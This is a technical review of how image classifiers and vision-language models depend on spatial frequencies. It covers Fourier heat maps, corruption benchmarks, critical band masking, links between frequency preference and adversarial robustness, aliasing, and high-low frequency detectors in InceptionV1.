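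Another approach is to add noise to only part of each training image, so the network still receives fine detail from the rest. In *FastDINOv2*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a DINOv2 transformer on smaller versions of the images for the first three quarters of training, then on full-sized images with a noisy square in each. Afterwards they trained a simple classifier on the transformer's output.

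On the 100-class version of ImageNet, accuracy changed as follows:

| | Ordinary DINOv2 | Reduced images, then noisy squares |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 32.1% | 57.5% |
| Fog | 47.1% | 47.9% |
| Lowered contrast | 51.5% | 56.1% |
| Pixelation | 51.8% | 49.2% |

This is quite different from the 2019 results, where protection against noise came with large losses in accuracy on fog and contrast. Most of the gain on noise seems to come from the noisy squares. Using the squares without the reduced images more than doubled accuracy on noise, from 22% to 49%, and slightly improved accuracy on fog and contrast. Using reduced images without noisy squares improved accuracy on contrast but lowered accuracy on Gaussian noise from 32% to 30%.

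The heat map improved over much of the spectrum but worsened at some middle-to-high frequencies, and accuracy on pixelated images fell. With a larger transformer trained on all of ImageNet, the average error on corrupted images was 56.7%, compared with 56.5% for ordinary DINOv2, and accuracy on clean images was 1.6 points lower. At that scale, the main benefit was that training took less than half the computation.

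Researchers still use Fourier heat maps to compare training methods, but they divide the spectrum in different ways. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026), which tests networks with most of their weights removed, counts a wave on a 32-pixel image as low-frequency if |u| + |v| is at most 8. By this rule, a wave with 5 cycles in each direction (about 7 cpi) is high-frequency, but a vertical grating of 8 cpi is low-frequency.

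### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a question as input and answers in text. These models differ from the 2019 classifiers in architecture, training data and task, so the old results may not apply.

Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, adapted a standard eye test. They showed models noise limited to a narrow band of frequencies and asked whether the image contained a pattern. The contrast at which a model answered "yes" half the time is its threshold, and its sensitivity is

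sensitivity(f) = 1 / threshold(f)

The researchers then tested two sizes of one model, InternVL3, on photographs from ten classes. In one test they added noise in a single frequency band, and in the other they weakened the photograph's content in that band. They adjusted the strength so that the average change to the pixels was the same for every band. In both tests, accuracy fell most at the frequencies where the model had been best at detecting patterns. Adding noise lowered accuracy more than weakening the content did.

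This is useful because it measures noise sensitivity and something close to reliance in the same models, and finds that both peak at similar frequencies. But the evidence for this comes from only two closely related models. The eye test also relies on the models' answers, so a model that tends to answer "yes" would appear more sensitive than it is. Some models often changed their answers across 25 ways of asking the question.

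Wani and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-2B had no particular weakness to high-frequency noise. They added low-frequency, high-frequency or unrestricted noise to 400 images, and the model changed its answer about 50% of the time with each type. However, their formula doesn't rescale the noise after filtering, so the bands may have contained different amounts of energy. The 50% rate is also surprisingly high, given that on the same benchmark shifting an image changed only 6% of the model's answers and rotating it changed 12%.

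Bucarelli, Wani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* that high-frequency corruptions are the least harmful. They applied 78 corruption settings to images and measured how much each changed the log-probability of the correct answer. For the larger of two Qwen3-VL models, tested on photographs, the average change was 0.20 for high-frequency corruptions, 1.50 for middle frequencies and 1.13 for low ones. High-frequency corruptions also had the smallest effect in two of the other three combinations of model and dataset, but in the remaining one they had a larger effect than low-frequency corruptions.

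This contradicts the 2019 maps less directly than it seems to. Only about 4% of the tests involved high-frequency corruptions, and the corruptions differed in strength, whereas every wave in a heat map has the same strength. Bucarelli and colleagues also use narrower frequency bands, and say that much of what earlier researchers called high-frequency falls into their middle bands.

Their explanation is that the question determines which frequencies matter. They take the Fourier transform of the model's attention map, which records how strongly the words of the question draw on each patch of the image. If W(ω) is the share of the map's energy in band ω, and D(ω) is the energy of a corruption in that band, the predicted effect is

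S = Σ W(ω) · D(ω)

The prediction had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.42 with the measured effect, so it accounts for about 7% to 17% of the variation. One weakness is that the top band covers different frequencies for W and D, because an attention map 16 patches wide can't represent more than 8 cycles across the image, while the corruption can contain much finer detail.

Bucarelli and colleagues also found that adding polite but empty wording to a question made the larger model's answers more stable. On photographs, accuracy rose from 81.6% to 82.9% for corrupted images and from 83.9% to 84.9% for clean ones, so most of the gain wasn't specific to corruption.

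*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) is the broadest test, covering 11 models and 133 corruption settings. The models often performed well under severe noise and compression. They did much worse with changes that move or resample pixels, such as enlarging or warping the image, which lowered accuracy by up to 34 percentage points. Even mild glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels, lowered accuracy by about 8 points on average, while severe darkening lowered it by less than 2.

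Turning the image upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 corruptions at their highest severity. The flip keeps the energy at every frequency the same and only mirrors the orientations of the waves, so no one could have predicted the damage from a chart of energy by frequency. Some of the errors may have a simpler cause, since the flip can change the correct answer to a question about what is above or below something else.

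## Whether frequency preference explains adversarial robustness

Adversarial training makes networks harder to attack and less sensitive to fine stripes. One hypothesis is that a classifier resists adversarial perturbations because it prefers certain image frequencies, either low ones or the ones people use to recognise objects.

The hypothesis has a correlational form, that robust classifiers tend to prefer low frequencies, and a causal form, that making a classifier prefer low frequencies makes it more robust. The correlational form could be true even if the causal form is false. For example, a training method that teaches a network the overall shapes of objects might produce both robustness and a preference for low frequencies, without the preference contributing to the robustness.

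"Preference" is also a loose term, because some of the studies measure reliance, some measure sensitivity to noise, and others infer a preference from the perturbations that fool a network.

### Critical band masking

Critical band masking, a method from hearing research, finds the frequencies that matter for a task by covering them with noise. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, used it to compare 14 people with 76 networks. The procedure was:

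1. Turn 224-pixel ImageNet photographs grey and reduce them to 20% of their contrast, which leaves room to add noise without exceeding the brightness range.
2. Add Gaussian noise filtered to a band one octave wide. The seven bands had centres at 1.75, 3.5, 7, 14, 28, 56 and 112 cpi, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.16.
3. Have the person or network choose among 16 categories, such as bird, knife and truck.
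4. For each band, find the noise strength at which accuracy drops below 50%.
5. Fit a bell-shaped curve to the results.

The curve is

f(x) = A · exp(−(x − μ)²/(2σ²))

where x numbers the bands from 0 to 6 and f(x) is the sensitivity to noise. A sensitivity of 4 means that noise of 0.02 was enough, and each step down doubles the noise required. The curve's centre is 1.75 · 2^μ cpi, and its width at half its height is 2σ√(ln 4) octaves.

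This measures sensitivity to noise, not reliance. Each band is an octave wide, so the noise is about equally strong relative to the image in every band, which isn't true of the waves in a Fourier heat map.

For people, the curve was centred at 39.6 cpi and was 1.00 octave wide. This band, from 28 to 56 cpi, is the human channel. Earlier experiments had found similarly narrow channels for recognising letters and detecting gratings, but Subramanian and colleagues were surprised that people used such a narrow one for photographs of varied objects.

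The width of 1.00 octave is less precise than it looks. The fitted curve is almost zero in every band except those centred on 28 and 56 cpi, so its width depends mainly on two values. A curve with a lower peak and a width of 1.3 octaves would pass through the same two values and still be close to zero elsewhere. When the researchers fitted a separate curve to each person's data, the average width was 1.43 octaves.

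The networks' channels were 2.30 to 5.98 octaves wide. Subramanian and colleagues describe this as two to four times the human width, although the widest is nearly six times. The upper figure is uncertain, because the network they name as the widest is also on their appendix's list of networks too inaccurate to test. Still, noise at both higher and lower frequencies clearly disrupted the networks but hardly affected people.

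Wide channels are common in neural networks but not inevitable. In a later study, *VFA*, Darvishi-Bayazi, Arefin and colleagues (2024) gave the same test to more than 1,200 models and found several with channels about as narrow as the human one. One version of BEiTv2, a vision transformer, matched the human curve exactly. Channels tended to be narrower in larger models and in those trained on more varied data.

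### Channel width, shape bias and robustness

Subramanian and colleagues also tested whether the channel could explain two other differences between networks and people. One is shape bias, which they measured with the 2019 images that mix shapes and textures. The channel's width, centre and peak sensitivity together accounted for 51% of the variation in shape bias across networks, and width alone accounted for 29%. Networks with narrower channels were more likely to name the shape rather than the texture.

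The results for adversarial robustness were less clear. Narrower channels were associated with greater robustness in networks without adversarial training, but with lower robustness in adversarially trained networks. In the adversarially trained networks, the three channel properties accounted for 66% of the variation in robustness.

That 66% is weak evidence because the paper's appendix excludes three of the ten networks of this kind, leaving only seven. A model with three predictors and seven data points would explain 3/6, or 50%, of the variation on average even if the predictors were random numbers. The separate links with width and peak sensitivity passed a strict significance test, but they depended on an unusually strong attack, which could change each pixel by up to a tenth of the brightness range. With the more common limit of 4/255, the link between width and robustness disappeared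 for adversarially trained networks. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that the weaker attack didn't reveal differences between these networks because even mild adversarial training protected against it.

Despite the opposite trends, they suggest that narrowing a network's channel might make it more robust. Darvishi-Bayazi and colleagues provide some correlational evidence that narrower channels help networks classify altered images, such as sketches and noisy or blurred photographs. Across their models, channel width had a correlation of −0.4 with accuracy on 17 sets of these images, so it accounts for about 16% of the variation in accuracy. They didn't test adversarial attacks.

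### How adversarial training can widen the channel

Adversarial training's widening of the channel seems to conflict with the 2019 heat maps, where adversarially trained networks were much less sensitive to high-frequency waves. One possible reason is the fixed 50% threshold. Suppose noise in one frequency band lowers two networks' accuracy by 10 percentage points each, from 90% to 80% in the first and from 55% to 45% in the second. Only the second falls below the threshold, so only its channel includes that band. Adversarially trained networks are especially likely to start with low accuracy because they do poorly on low-contrast images.

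Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, corrected for the fixed threshold by dividing each network's accuracy by its accuracy on low-contrast images without noise. They also tested each combination of frequency band and noise strength on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images instead of a few dozen. They compared 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in training. The channel still widened with adversarial training, in one series from 5.67 octaves for the network trained without perturbations to 7.92 octaves for the one trained with the largest, so the fixed threshold can't be the whole explanation.

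But a wider channel can be less sensitive at high frequencies, because width is measured relative to the curve's own peak. Putting Gavrikov and Keuper's fitted values into the formula above gives the noise needed to halve each network's accuracy:

| Band | No adversarial perturbations | Largest perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| 112 cpi | about 0.026 | about 0.042 |
| 1.75 cpi | about 0.23 | about 0.14 |

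The adversarially trained network tolerates more noise at the highest frequencies and less at the lowest. Its curve is lower and flatter, and therefore wider. The heat maps have a similar pattern.

This explanation works less well for moderate adversarial training, which widened the channel to 7.86 octaves without reducing its peak. The test may have missed an improvement, because its weakest noise already defeated the standard network in some bands, so it couldn't measure how much weaker the noise could be and still defeat that network. The test images' low contrast also makes any noise five times as strong relative to the image as it would be in an ordinary photograph.

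There is reason for some caution about the fitted widths. The centres of the lowest and highest bands are only six octaves apart, so a width of nearly eight octaves is an extrapolation. Many of the 48 networks also have exactly the same fitted width, because the thresholds can take only a few values.

### Evidence for a low-frequency preference

The evidence that robust networks prefer low frequencies is more consistent. In *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) began with two networks trained to classify images while imitating recorded activity from an animal's primary visual cortex. One used recordings from mice and the other from monkeys. Both were harder to attack than ordinary networks with the same architecture.

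To measure frequency preference, the researchers found the smallest perturbation that would fool each network and calculated its half-power frequency, the frequency below which half of the perturbation's energy lies. They also made hybrid images, which combine the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another. As the boundary between low and high frequencies rises, the hybrid contains more of the first photograph. The reversal frequency is the boundary at which the network is equally likely to choose either photograph's label, so a lower value means a stronger preference for low frequencies.

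| | Mouse: ordinary network | Mouse: guided network | Monkey: ordinary network | Monkey: guided network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average smallest perturbation, per pixel | 1.34/255 | 3.09/255 | 1.93/255 | 2.64/255 |
| Half-power frequency | 14.1 cpi | 10.1 cpi | 20.2 cpi | 19.6 cpi |
| Reversal frequency | 8.4 cpi | 5.9 cpi | 13.6 cpi | 12.0 cpi |

The mouse results fit the hypothesis well, but the monkey results fit it less well. An attacker needed 37% larger perturbations even though their half-power frequency hardly changed. Li and colleagues suggest that monkey visual cortex also represents robust features that aren't low-frequency.

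Networks trained without brain data also showed a low-frequency preference. On CIFAR-10, all the networks trained to resist attacks or corruptions had lower half-power frequencies than the standard ones. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (2022) reports that, in tests with small gratings of ten frequencies, individual units' preferred frequencies were more like those of cells in macaque V1 when the network was robust.

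Li and colleagues also tried an intervention. They put a fixed blur in front of a CIFAR-10 network and trained the network behind it. The blur had a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels, so it passed a fraction

exp(−2π² · 1.5² · (f/32)²)

of the amplitude of a wave at f cpi, or about 50% at 4 cpi and 6% at 8 cpi. The network became more robust, and the researchers count this as support for the causal hypothesis.

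Blocking high frequencies with a blur can improve adversarial robustness, partly because the blur weakens the attack. At 8 cpi, an attacker has to make a wave 16 times as strong to have the same effect. Adversarially trained networks have no such filter, so they may be robust for a different reason. Too much blur also reduced accuracy on corrupted images. Frequency preference was more weakly related to robustness on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

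Gavrikov and Keuper's data are a stronger test of the correlation because all their networks have the same architecture. Their low-frequency score is accuracy on heavily low-passed images divided by accuracy on ordinary ones, so it measures how much of its accuracy a network keeps when given only low frequencies. The attack in this table could change each pixel by at most 0.5/255. ε limits the overall size of the perturbations used in adversarial training.

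| Training | Low-frequency score | Channel width, in octaves | Ordinary images | Images under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbations (ε = 0) | 0.62 | 5.67 | 76% | 19% |
| Adversarial, ε = 1 | 0.75 | 7.86 | 70% | 64% |
| Adversarial, ε = 5 | 0.78 | 7.92 | 56% | 54% |
| AugMix | 0.74 | 4.74 | 78% | 31% |
| NoisyMix | 0.75 | 4.74 | 77% | 51% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 0.84 | 4.67 | 76% | 40% |

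Across all 48 networks, those with higher low-frequency scores tended to be more robust to attacks, but a low-frequency preference isn't enough for strong robustness. The networks trained with AugMix, with NoisyMix and with moderate adversarial training have almost the same score, yet their accuracy under attack ranges from 31% to 64%. The network trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix has the highest score but is much less robust than the adversarially trained ones. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that none of the biases they tested can by itself explain how well a network generalises.

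### What perturbation spectra measure

Many of these studies infer a network's preference from the spectrum of its adversarial perturbations. If P(u, v) is a perturbation's power at each frequency, the share in band B is

share(B) = Σ P(u, v) over the band / Σ P(u, v) over all frequencies

An attacker should concentrate a limited perturbation where the network is most sensitive, so the perturbation's spectrum is a reasonable measure of relative sensitivity, but researchers often describe it as measuring reliance. The earlier classifier, with the score x_L + 4x_H, shows why the difference matters. For a fixed amount of energy, the most effective perturbation is four times as large in the high band as in the low one. The high band then gets 16/17, or 94%, of the energy, even though the classifier gets almost all of its score from low frequencies.

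Spectra in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) suggest that the older view of standard networks as mainly sensitive to high frequencies doesn't fully apply to transformers. The paper compares attacks on a standard and an adversarially trained vision transformer on ImageNet. The standard transformer's perturbations had relatively less high-frequency content than those of a standard CIFAR-10 network, and were stronger at middle frequencies than those of the adversarially trained transformer. Adversarial training therefore still changed the spectrum, but much of the difference was at middle frequencies. The paper scales each spectrum to its own maximum, so the comparison covers the spectra's shapes, not the networks' overall sensitivity.

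In the same study, Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. On CIFAR-10, adversarial perturbations against this classifier had little high-frequency content, like those against an adversarially trained network. But the classifier was only somewhat more robust than a standard network and needed adversarial training to become competitive. A network's perturbations can therefore have little high-frequency content even when it lacks most of the robustness of an adversarially trained network.

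### Networks guided by human brain data

*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of the causal hypothesis. It started with ResNet-18 networks that an earlier project had trained to classify images while matching brain scans of people looking at photographs. Each network matched one of seven areas along the visual pathway, from V1 to the temporal-occipital area. Networks that matched later areas were more robust. Matching random signals, or brain responses to the wrong photographs, didn't produce the same benefit.

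Shao and colleagues attacked the networks with perturbations of at most 4/255 per pixel and kept the ones that worked. They measured how much each network's perturbation shares differed from those of an unguided network, then correlated the differences with its gain in robustness:

| Band | Rank correlation with robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 cpi | 0.87 |
| 7–14 cpi | −0.67 |
| 28–56 cpi (the human channel) | 0.98 |
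| 56–112 cpi | −0.81 |

With ten networks, a correlation of 0.98 means that ranking them by their share in the human channel gives almost the same order as ranking them by robustness, with about two pairs of neighbours swapped. The pattern also held for other attack methods and strengths.

However, the correlations aren't independent, because a network's shares add up to 100% and an increase in one band requires a decrease elsewhere. Seven of the ten networks also form a sequence from earlier to later brain areas, and anything else that changes steadily along that sequence would correlate with robustness too.

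### Training with scrambled phases

To find out whether the preference causes the robustness, Shao and colleagues trained new networks to prefer particular frequencies without using any brain data. They did this by scrambling the phases of the other frequencies in some of the training images. If φ is the original phase of a wave and φᵣ is a random one, the new phase is

φ′ = angle of [M · e^(iφ) + (1 − M) · e^(iφᵣ)]

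M is 1 for frequencies to preserve and 0 for frequencies to scramble completely, with values in between for a gradual transition. The amplitudes stay the same, so the scrambled frequencies keep their energy, but they contain little information about the object because phase carries most of what makes a scene recognisable.

For the human channel, M was a bell-shaped curve with the width and centre from Subramanian and colleagues' fit. The printed formula, however, puts the centre at 2^4.5, about 23 cpi, because it omits the factor of 1.75. This may be only a slip in notation, since the trained networks' perturbation shares did rise in the intended band.

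The researchers used ResNet-18 and 50 ImageNet classes, and trained five networks for each condition. They scrambled 30% of the training images for a weak bias and 50% for a strong one in most conditions. They then measured accuracy on ordinary test images under attacks of seven strengths:

| Frequencies preserved during training | Effect on robustness |
|---|---|
| Human channel | Lower, and lower still with a stronger bias |
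| Below 3.5 cpi | About the same or slightly higher |
| Low frequencies, with gradual cut-offs | About the same or slightly higher |
| Human channel in some images, below 3.5 cpi in others | Lower |
| Everything except the human channel | Lower |
| Everything except below 3.5 cpi | Lower, by more than when only the human channel was scrambled |

The human-channel result is strong evidence that preferring this band is not enough to make a network robust. The intervention reduced robustness, although the 0.98 correlation had suggested it would help. Scrambling only the human channel also reduced robustness, so information there may be useful, but less so than information at the lowest frequencies.

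The low-frequency result is less decisive. In a separate comparison, Shao and colleagues gave low-frequency training to networks that started from the same kind of pretrained weights as the brain-guided ones. The best of these was as robust as the network guided by LO, a later visual area, but its shift towards low frequencies was up to four times as large as the guided networks' shifts. If robustness increased in proportion to the shift, the guided network's smaller shift would explain only about a quarter of its gain. The relationship may not be proportional, though, because too strong a preference for low frequencies can be harmful, as Li and colleagues found with blur.

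Shao and colleagues think the frequency preference is mostly a by-product. In their view, training on brain data leads a network to arrange its internal activity so that categories are easier to separate, and the features that help with this happen to be concentrated in certain frequencies. To check whether scrambling produced a similar arrangement, they compared how the networks and one person's brain grouped 1,000 photographs. The scrambled-image networks' groupings were hardly more brain-like than those of ordinary networks. This fits their explanation, but it doesn't show that the arrangement causes the robustness.

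### What else scrambling changes

Scrambling some frequencies in the training images changes which frequencies are informative, but it also breaks up sharp edges, because a sharp edge exists only where waves of many frequencies line up. A network trained this way to prefer the human channel has therefore also seen many images with broken outlines, which could reduce its robustness for reasons unrelated to the channel. One could test this by scrambling an equal amount of energy at randomly chosen frequencies and checking whether robustness falls by a similar amount.

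Training on a mix of altered and ordinary images may teach a network to use low frequencies without making it prefer them. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* (2023) reports that networks trained on both blurred and sharp images could recognise objects across a broader range of frequencies. When Shao and colleagues removed frequencies instead of scrambling them, the networks' preferences also didn't shift cleanly, and their robustness didn't improve.

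The robustness measure counts correct answers under attack, so a network that is less accurate on ordinary images tends to score lower. Dividing accuracy under attack by accuracy on ordinary images would help separate a loss of robustness from a general loss of accuracy.

Shao and colleagues also point out that their method biases the whole network. In the brain, individual cells prefer different frequencies, and these preferences may come partly from the structure of the cells' receptive fields rather than from experience. Building such preferences into a network's units might have a different effect from changing its training images.

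A better test of brain guidance would be to train a network to match area TO while penalising any change in its perturbation spectrum, which would keep the guidance but remove the frequency shift. If the network became as robust as one guided without the penalty, the shift couldn't explain its robustness. If most of the benefit disappeared, the frequency preference would matter more than the scrambling experiments suggest, although the penalty might also interfere with whatever else the network learns from the brain data.

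## Whether the detectors account for a classifier's frequency sensitivity

Noise and added stripes make standard classifiers fail, and the early layers of the same classifiers contain units that depend on fine detail. It is tempting to connect the two in an argument with four steps:

1. High-low frequency detectors need high-frequency input on one side of their receptive fields.
2. Noise and blur disturb that input.
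3. The detectors then respond less reliably, so later units find object boundaries less well.
4. The classifier makes more mistakes because it has lost those boundaries.

In InceptionV1, the weights and tuning curves of the HF-factor are good evidence for the first step. The second step follows from simple arithmetic, although the size of the effect depends on the noise. The evidence for the third is the connection weights in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, which show that boundary units receive input from the detectors but not how much they depend on it. Nobody seems to have tested the fourth.

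Even if every step is true, the detectors might account for very little of the classifier's frequency sensitivity. Noise also disturbs the other 241 units in mixed3a, and the errors could come from any of them.

### Two scales of "high"

The argument uses "high frequency" as if it meant the same thing for a detector and for a whole classifier. A filter has a fixed size in pixels, so wavelength is the fairest basis for comparing the two.

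| Source of the frequency | Wavelength, in pixels | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| One full cycle in a mixed3a detector's receptive field | 43 | about 5 cpi at width 224 |
| One full cycle in a conv2d2 unit's receptive field | 19 | about 12 cpi at width 224 |
| Human channel | 4 to 8 | 28 to 56 cpi at width 224 |
| High-frequency part of a CIFAR-10 image split at r = 12 | under 2.7 | above 12 cpi at width 32 |

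Although 12 cpi appears twice, the wavelengths differ by a factor of seven. Stripes as fine as those in the last row would have a frequency above 84 cpi in a 224-pixel image.

The two scales may still overlap, because a conv2d2 unit may respond to wavelengths much shorter than 19 pixels, including those in the human channel. The published tuning curves for the HF-factor don't show whether this happens, because the shortest wavelength they cover is a tenth of the input image's width.

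It's also doubtful that InceptionV1 is especially sensitive to the highest frequencies. In *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) used heat maps to show that four ImageNet classifiers, including GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) with added normalization layers, were relatively robust to high frequencies and more sensitive to low and middle ones. The researchers then chose the single wave that worked best on average across the four networks. With a limit of 10/255 per pixel, it changed GoogLeNet's answer for 35% of images, compared with 8% for random noise with the same limit.

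This conflicts less with the ImageNet maps of Yin and colleagues than it seems to. Their main maps stop at 31 cycles in each direction, which is a low or middle frequency for a 224-pixel image. They also mapped the whole spectrum with much stronger waves, and found error rates of at least 95% over a large area around the lowest frequencies. A middle frequency for the classifier could be a high one for a detector, so these results don't rule out a connection. But "classifiers fail at high frequencies" poorly describes the sensitivity that the detectors would have to explain.

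How much a classifier depends on fine detail also varies with the task. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that removing high-frequency components had little effect on accuracy for images altered by fog, blur or elastic warping, but a larger effect for CIFAR-10 and TextileNet, a dataset of textiles.

### A wave's path through the network

The second step of the argument assumes that high-frequency noise reaches the detectors as high-frequency noise. A plain convolution does preserve the frequency. In one dimension, a filter with weights w(j) turns a wave of frequency f into

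Σⱼ w(j) · e^(2πif(x + j)/N) = W(f) · e^(2πifx/N), where W(f) = Σⱼ w(j) · e^(2πifj/N)

The output is the same wave with its amplitude multiplied by |W(f)|. For the high-frequency filter in the earlier example, ¼ · (1, −1, 1, −1), this factor is 1 at a wavelength of 2 pixels and 0 at a wavelength of 4.

Stacking such convolutions only multiplies the factors together. Tsuzuku and Sato use this to prove that, in a network with no rectifiers or downsampling, a single wave can disturb the output as much as any other perturbation of equal energy. The proof assumes that the image wraps around at its edges.

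Rectifiers change the picture. For a cosine wave with phase θ,

max(0, cos θ) = 1/π + ½ cos θ + (2/3π) cos 2θ − …

A wave of 40 cpi therefore produces a constant level of about 0.32, a half-strength wave at 40 cpi, and a weaker wave at 80 cpi. A high-low frequency detector needs the constant level because that level doesn't depend on where the crests fall.

A rectifier can also stop a weak wave completely. If a unit's constant is −0.3, a wave of amplitude 0.2 never makes the rectifier's input positive, but a wave of amplitude 0.6 does. Stamatescu and McDonnell (2018) point out in *Diagnosing Convolutional Neural Networks using their Spectral Response* that a whole network's amplification of a wave therefore depends on the wave's amplitude as well as its frequency. Before measuring the network, they approximate it as linear near a particular image.

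Downsampling can change a wave's frequency. If a layer keeps every second pixel of a 224-pixel row, a wave of 100 cycles has exactly the same values at the remaining 112 positions as a wave of 12 cycles. This is called aliasing. Ribeiro and Schön (2021), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, give the general formula, which in one dimension is

X′(k) = (1/r) · Σₘ X(k + m·N/r)

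Here X and X′ are the Fourier transforms before and after keeping every r-th value, and m runs from 0 to r − 1. Each frequency in the smaller signal is an average of r frequencies in the original, and X′ alone isn't enough to tell which of them contributed.

InceptionV1 samples the image every 2 pixels in conv2d0, every 4 in conv2d1 and conv2d2, and every 8 in mixed3a. These grids can represent frequencies up to 56, 28 and 14 cpi respectively, so by conv2d2 the whole human channel is above the limit. The detectors may still respond to texture in that channel, because the first layer's grid is fine enough to represent it and the rectifier produces an even level. That level has a frequency of zero, so no amount of downsampling removes it.

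The leftover waves are more of a problem because the LF-factor could respond to fine stripes that alias into a coarse pattern. The detector would then receive evidence of both fine and coarse texture from the same side. How often this happens in InceptionV1 is unknown.

### Whether aliasing causes errors

Aliasing matters to the linking argument because it can let high-frequency noise cause errors without involving the detectors. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022), in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, identify rectifiers, subsampling and max pooling as possible causes of aliasing. InceptionV1 uses all three before mixed3a. A network could in principle learn filters that remove the frequencies that cause aliasing before these operations, but according to *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* (2021), some layers have filters too small to do this.

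Ribeiro and Schön measured aliasing at the seven places where ResNet34 downsamples its activity. They counted a frequency component as aliased if a substantial part of it came from a different frequency before downsampling. About half of the components were aliased, mostly in the later layers. But the share was almost the same for correctly and incorrectly classified images, and adversarial perturbations increased it only slightly.

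They also trained networks to identify which of 400 frequencies a noisy wave had. One reached 99.2% accuracy even though more than half of its internal components were aliased. Adding channels improved performance but adding layers didn't, so they suggest that different channels preserve enough information for later layers to recover the original frequency.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba added blurring around the networks' rectifiers and downsampling steps, and modified the rectifiers so that at least 60% of each channel's values passed through. On CIFAR-10 and a small version of ImageNet, these changes made the networks harder to attack, even without adversarial training. Robustness peaked when they changed no more than the first four of a network's five blocks.

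An intervention is usually better evidence than a correlation, but this one did more than reduce aliasing. Blurring inside a network also weakens high-frequency perturbations directly, and the modified rectifier changes what every unit computes. Ribeiro and Schön's measure counts how many components are aliased but doesn't show whether the classifier uses them. A small amount of aliasing could do a lot of damage if it affects components the classifier relies on. *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* (2023) cites an earlier finding that adversarially robust networks alias less when they downsample, which fits either account.

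### Noise in the worked example

Adding noise to the earlier worked example gives an idea of how much a detector's response could shrink, though the numbers are only illustrative.

Suppose the textured side produces a response of strength 1 in the high-frequency filter and the flat side produces none, where strength is the root mean square. Independent noise of strength s adds to the texture in squares, so the difference between the sides becomes

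D(s) = √(1 + s²) − s

| Noise, s | Textured side | Flat side | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 2 | 0.24 |

If a unit compares rectified averages instead, as in the original example, Gaussian noise of strength 1 reduces the difference to 37% of its noise-free value. But the size of this reduction depends on the non-linearity. If the unit compared squared responses, noise of strength s would cancel exactly, since (1 + s²) − s² = 1.

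Blur weakens the texture on the textured side instead of adding any to the flat side. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 1 pixel leaves about 95% of a wave's amplitude at a wavelength of 19 pixels, 73% at 8 pixels and 29% at 4. A mild blur could therefore stop the detectors from firing or hardly affect them, depending on which wavelengths the HF-factor responds to.

The example also suggests a reason to doubt the linking argument. If noise covers a smooth wall, both sides of a detector's receptive field receive the same amount on average, so the subtraction cancels it. An ordinary fine-texture unit doesn't compare the two sides, so it would respond to the noise all over the wall. The detectors therefore seem more likely to stop responding in noise than to respond to boundaries that aren't there, and texture units seem a more likely source of the false responses.

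### Evidence from inside the networks

Yin and colleagues came close to measuring this. Besides charting errors, they made heat maps for the layers inside a CIFAR-10 classifier. If z_h(X) is the output of layer h for image X, and X′ is the same image with a wave of frequency (u, v) added, the map is

Z_h(u, v) = average of ‖z_h(X) − z_h(X′)‖

In an appendix, the paper maps the first convolution, the three main blocks of the network and its final scores for five training methods, but it draws no conclusions from these maps.

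The maps can't test the linking argument because each one combines all the units in a layer. Sixteen units that each change by 1 give the same combined value as one unit that changes by 4. Making the same map for only the fifteen detectors in InceptionV1 would take little compute and show which frequencies disturb them most.

Wang and colleagues, who split CIFAR-10 images at a radius, looked at the weights of the first layer. Adversarially trained networks had smoother filters, with less abrupt changes between neighbouring weights. A smooth filter has a small |W(f)| at high frequencies, so it lets less fine detail through. To test whether smoothness itself helps, they took trained networks and, without retraining them, added to each first-layer weight a fraction ρ of its eight neighbours:

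new w(i, j) = w(i, j) + ρ · Σ w(h, k)

The table shows accuracy for ρ = 1. The attack improves its perturbation in small steps. The limits assume a brightness range of 0 to 1.

| Network | Ordinary images | Attack limit 0.03 | Attack limit 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Standard, smoothed | 63.1% | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| Adversarially trained | 70.7% | 40.3% | 3.8% |
| Adversarially trained, smoothed | 63.8% | 33.7% | 13.1% |

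Smoothing made the standard network slightly more robust but lowered its ordinary accuracy by 22 points. The intervention is crude because it makes a filter with nine equal weights nine times as strong, which could disrupt later layers for reasons unrelated to frequency. Wang and colleagues also warn that the link between smoothness and image frequency may hold only in the first layer, since later filters don't act on the image directly. The result therefore concerns the input to every later unit and isn't specific to the detectors.

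In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) compared standard and adversarially trained versions of three networks. They measured roughness by adding up the differences between neighbouring weights and averaging over the convolutional layers. They tested corrupted images only if both versions had classified the originals correctly.

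| | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roughness, standard | 110 | 37 | 18 |
| Roughness, adversarially trained | 64 | 23 | 20 |
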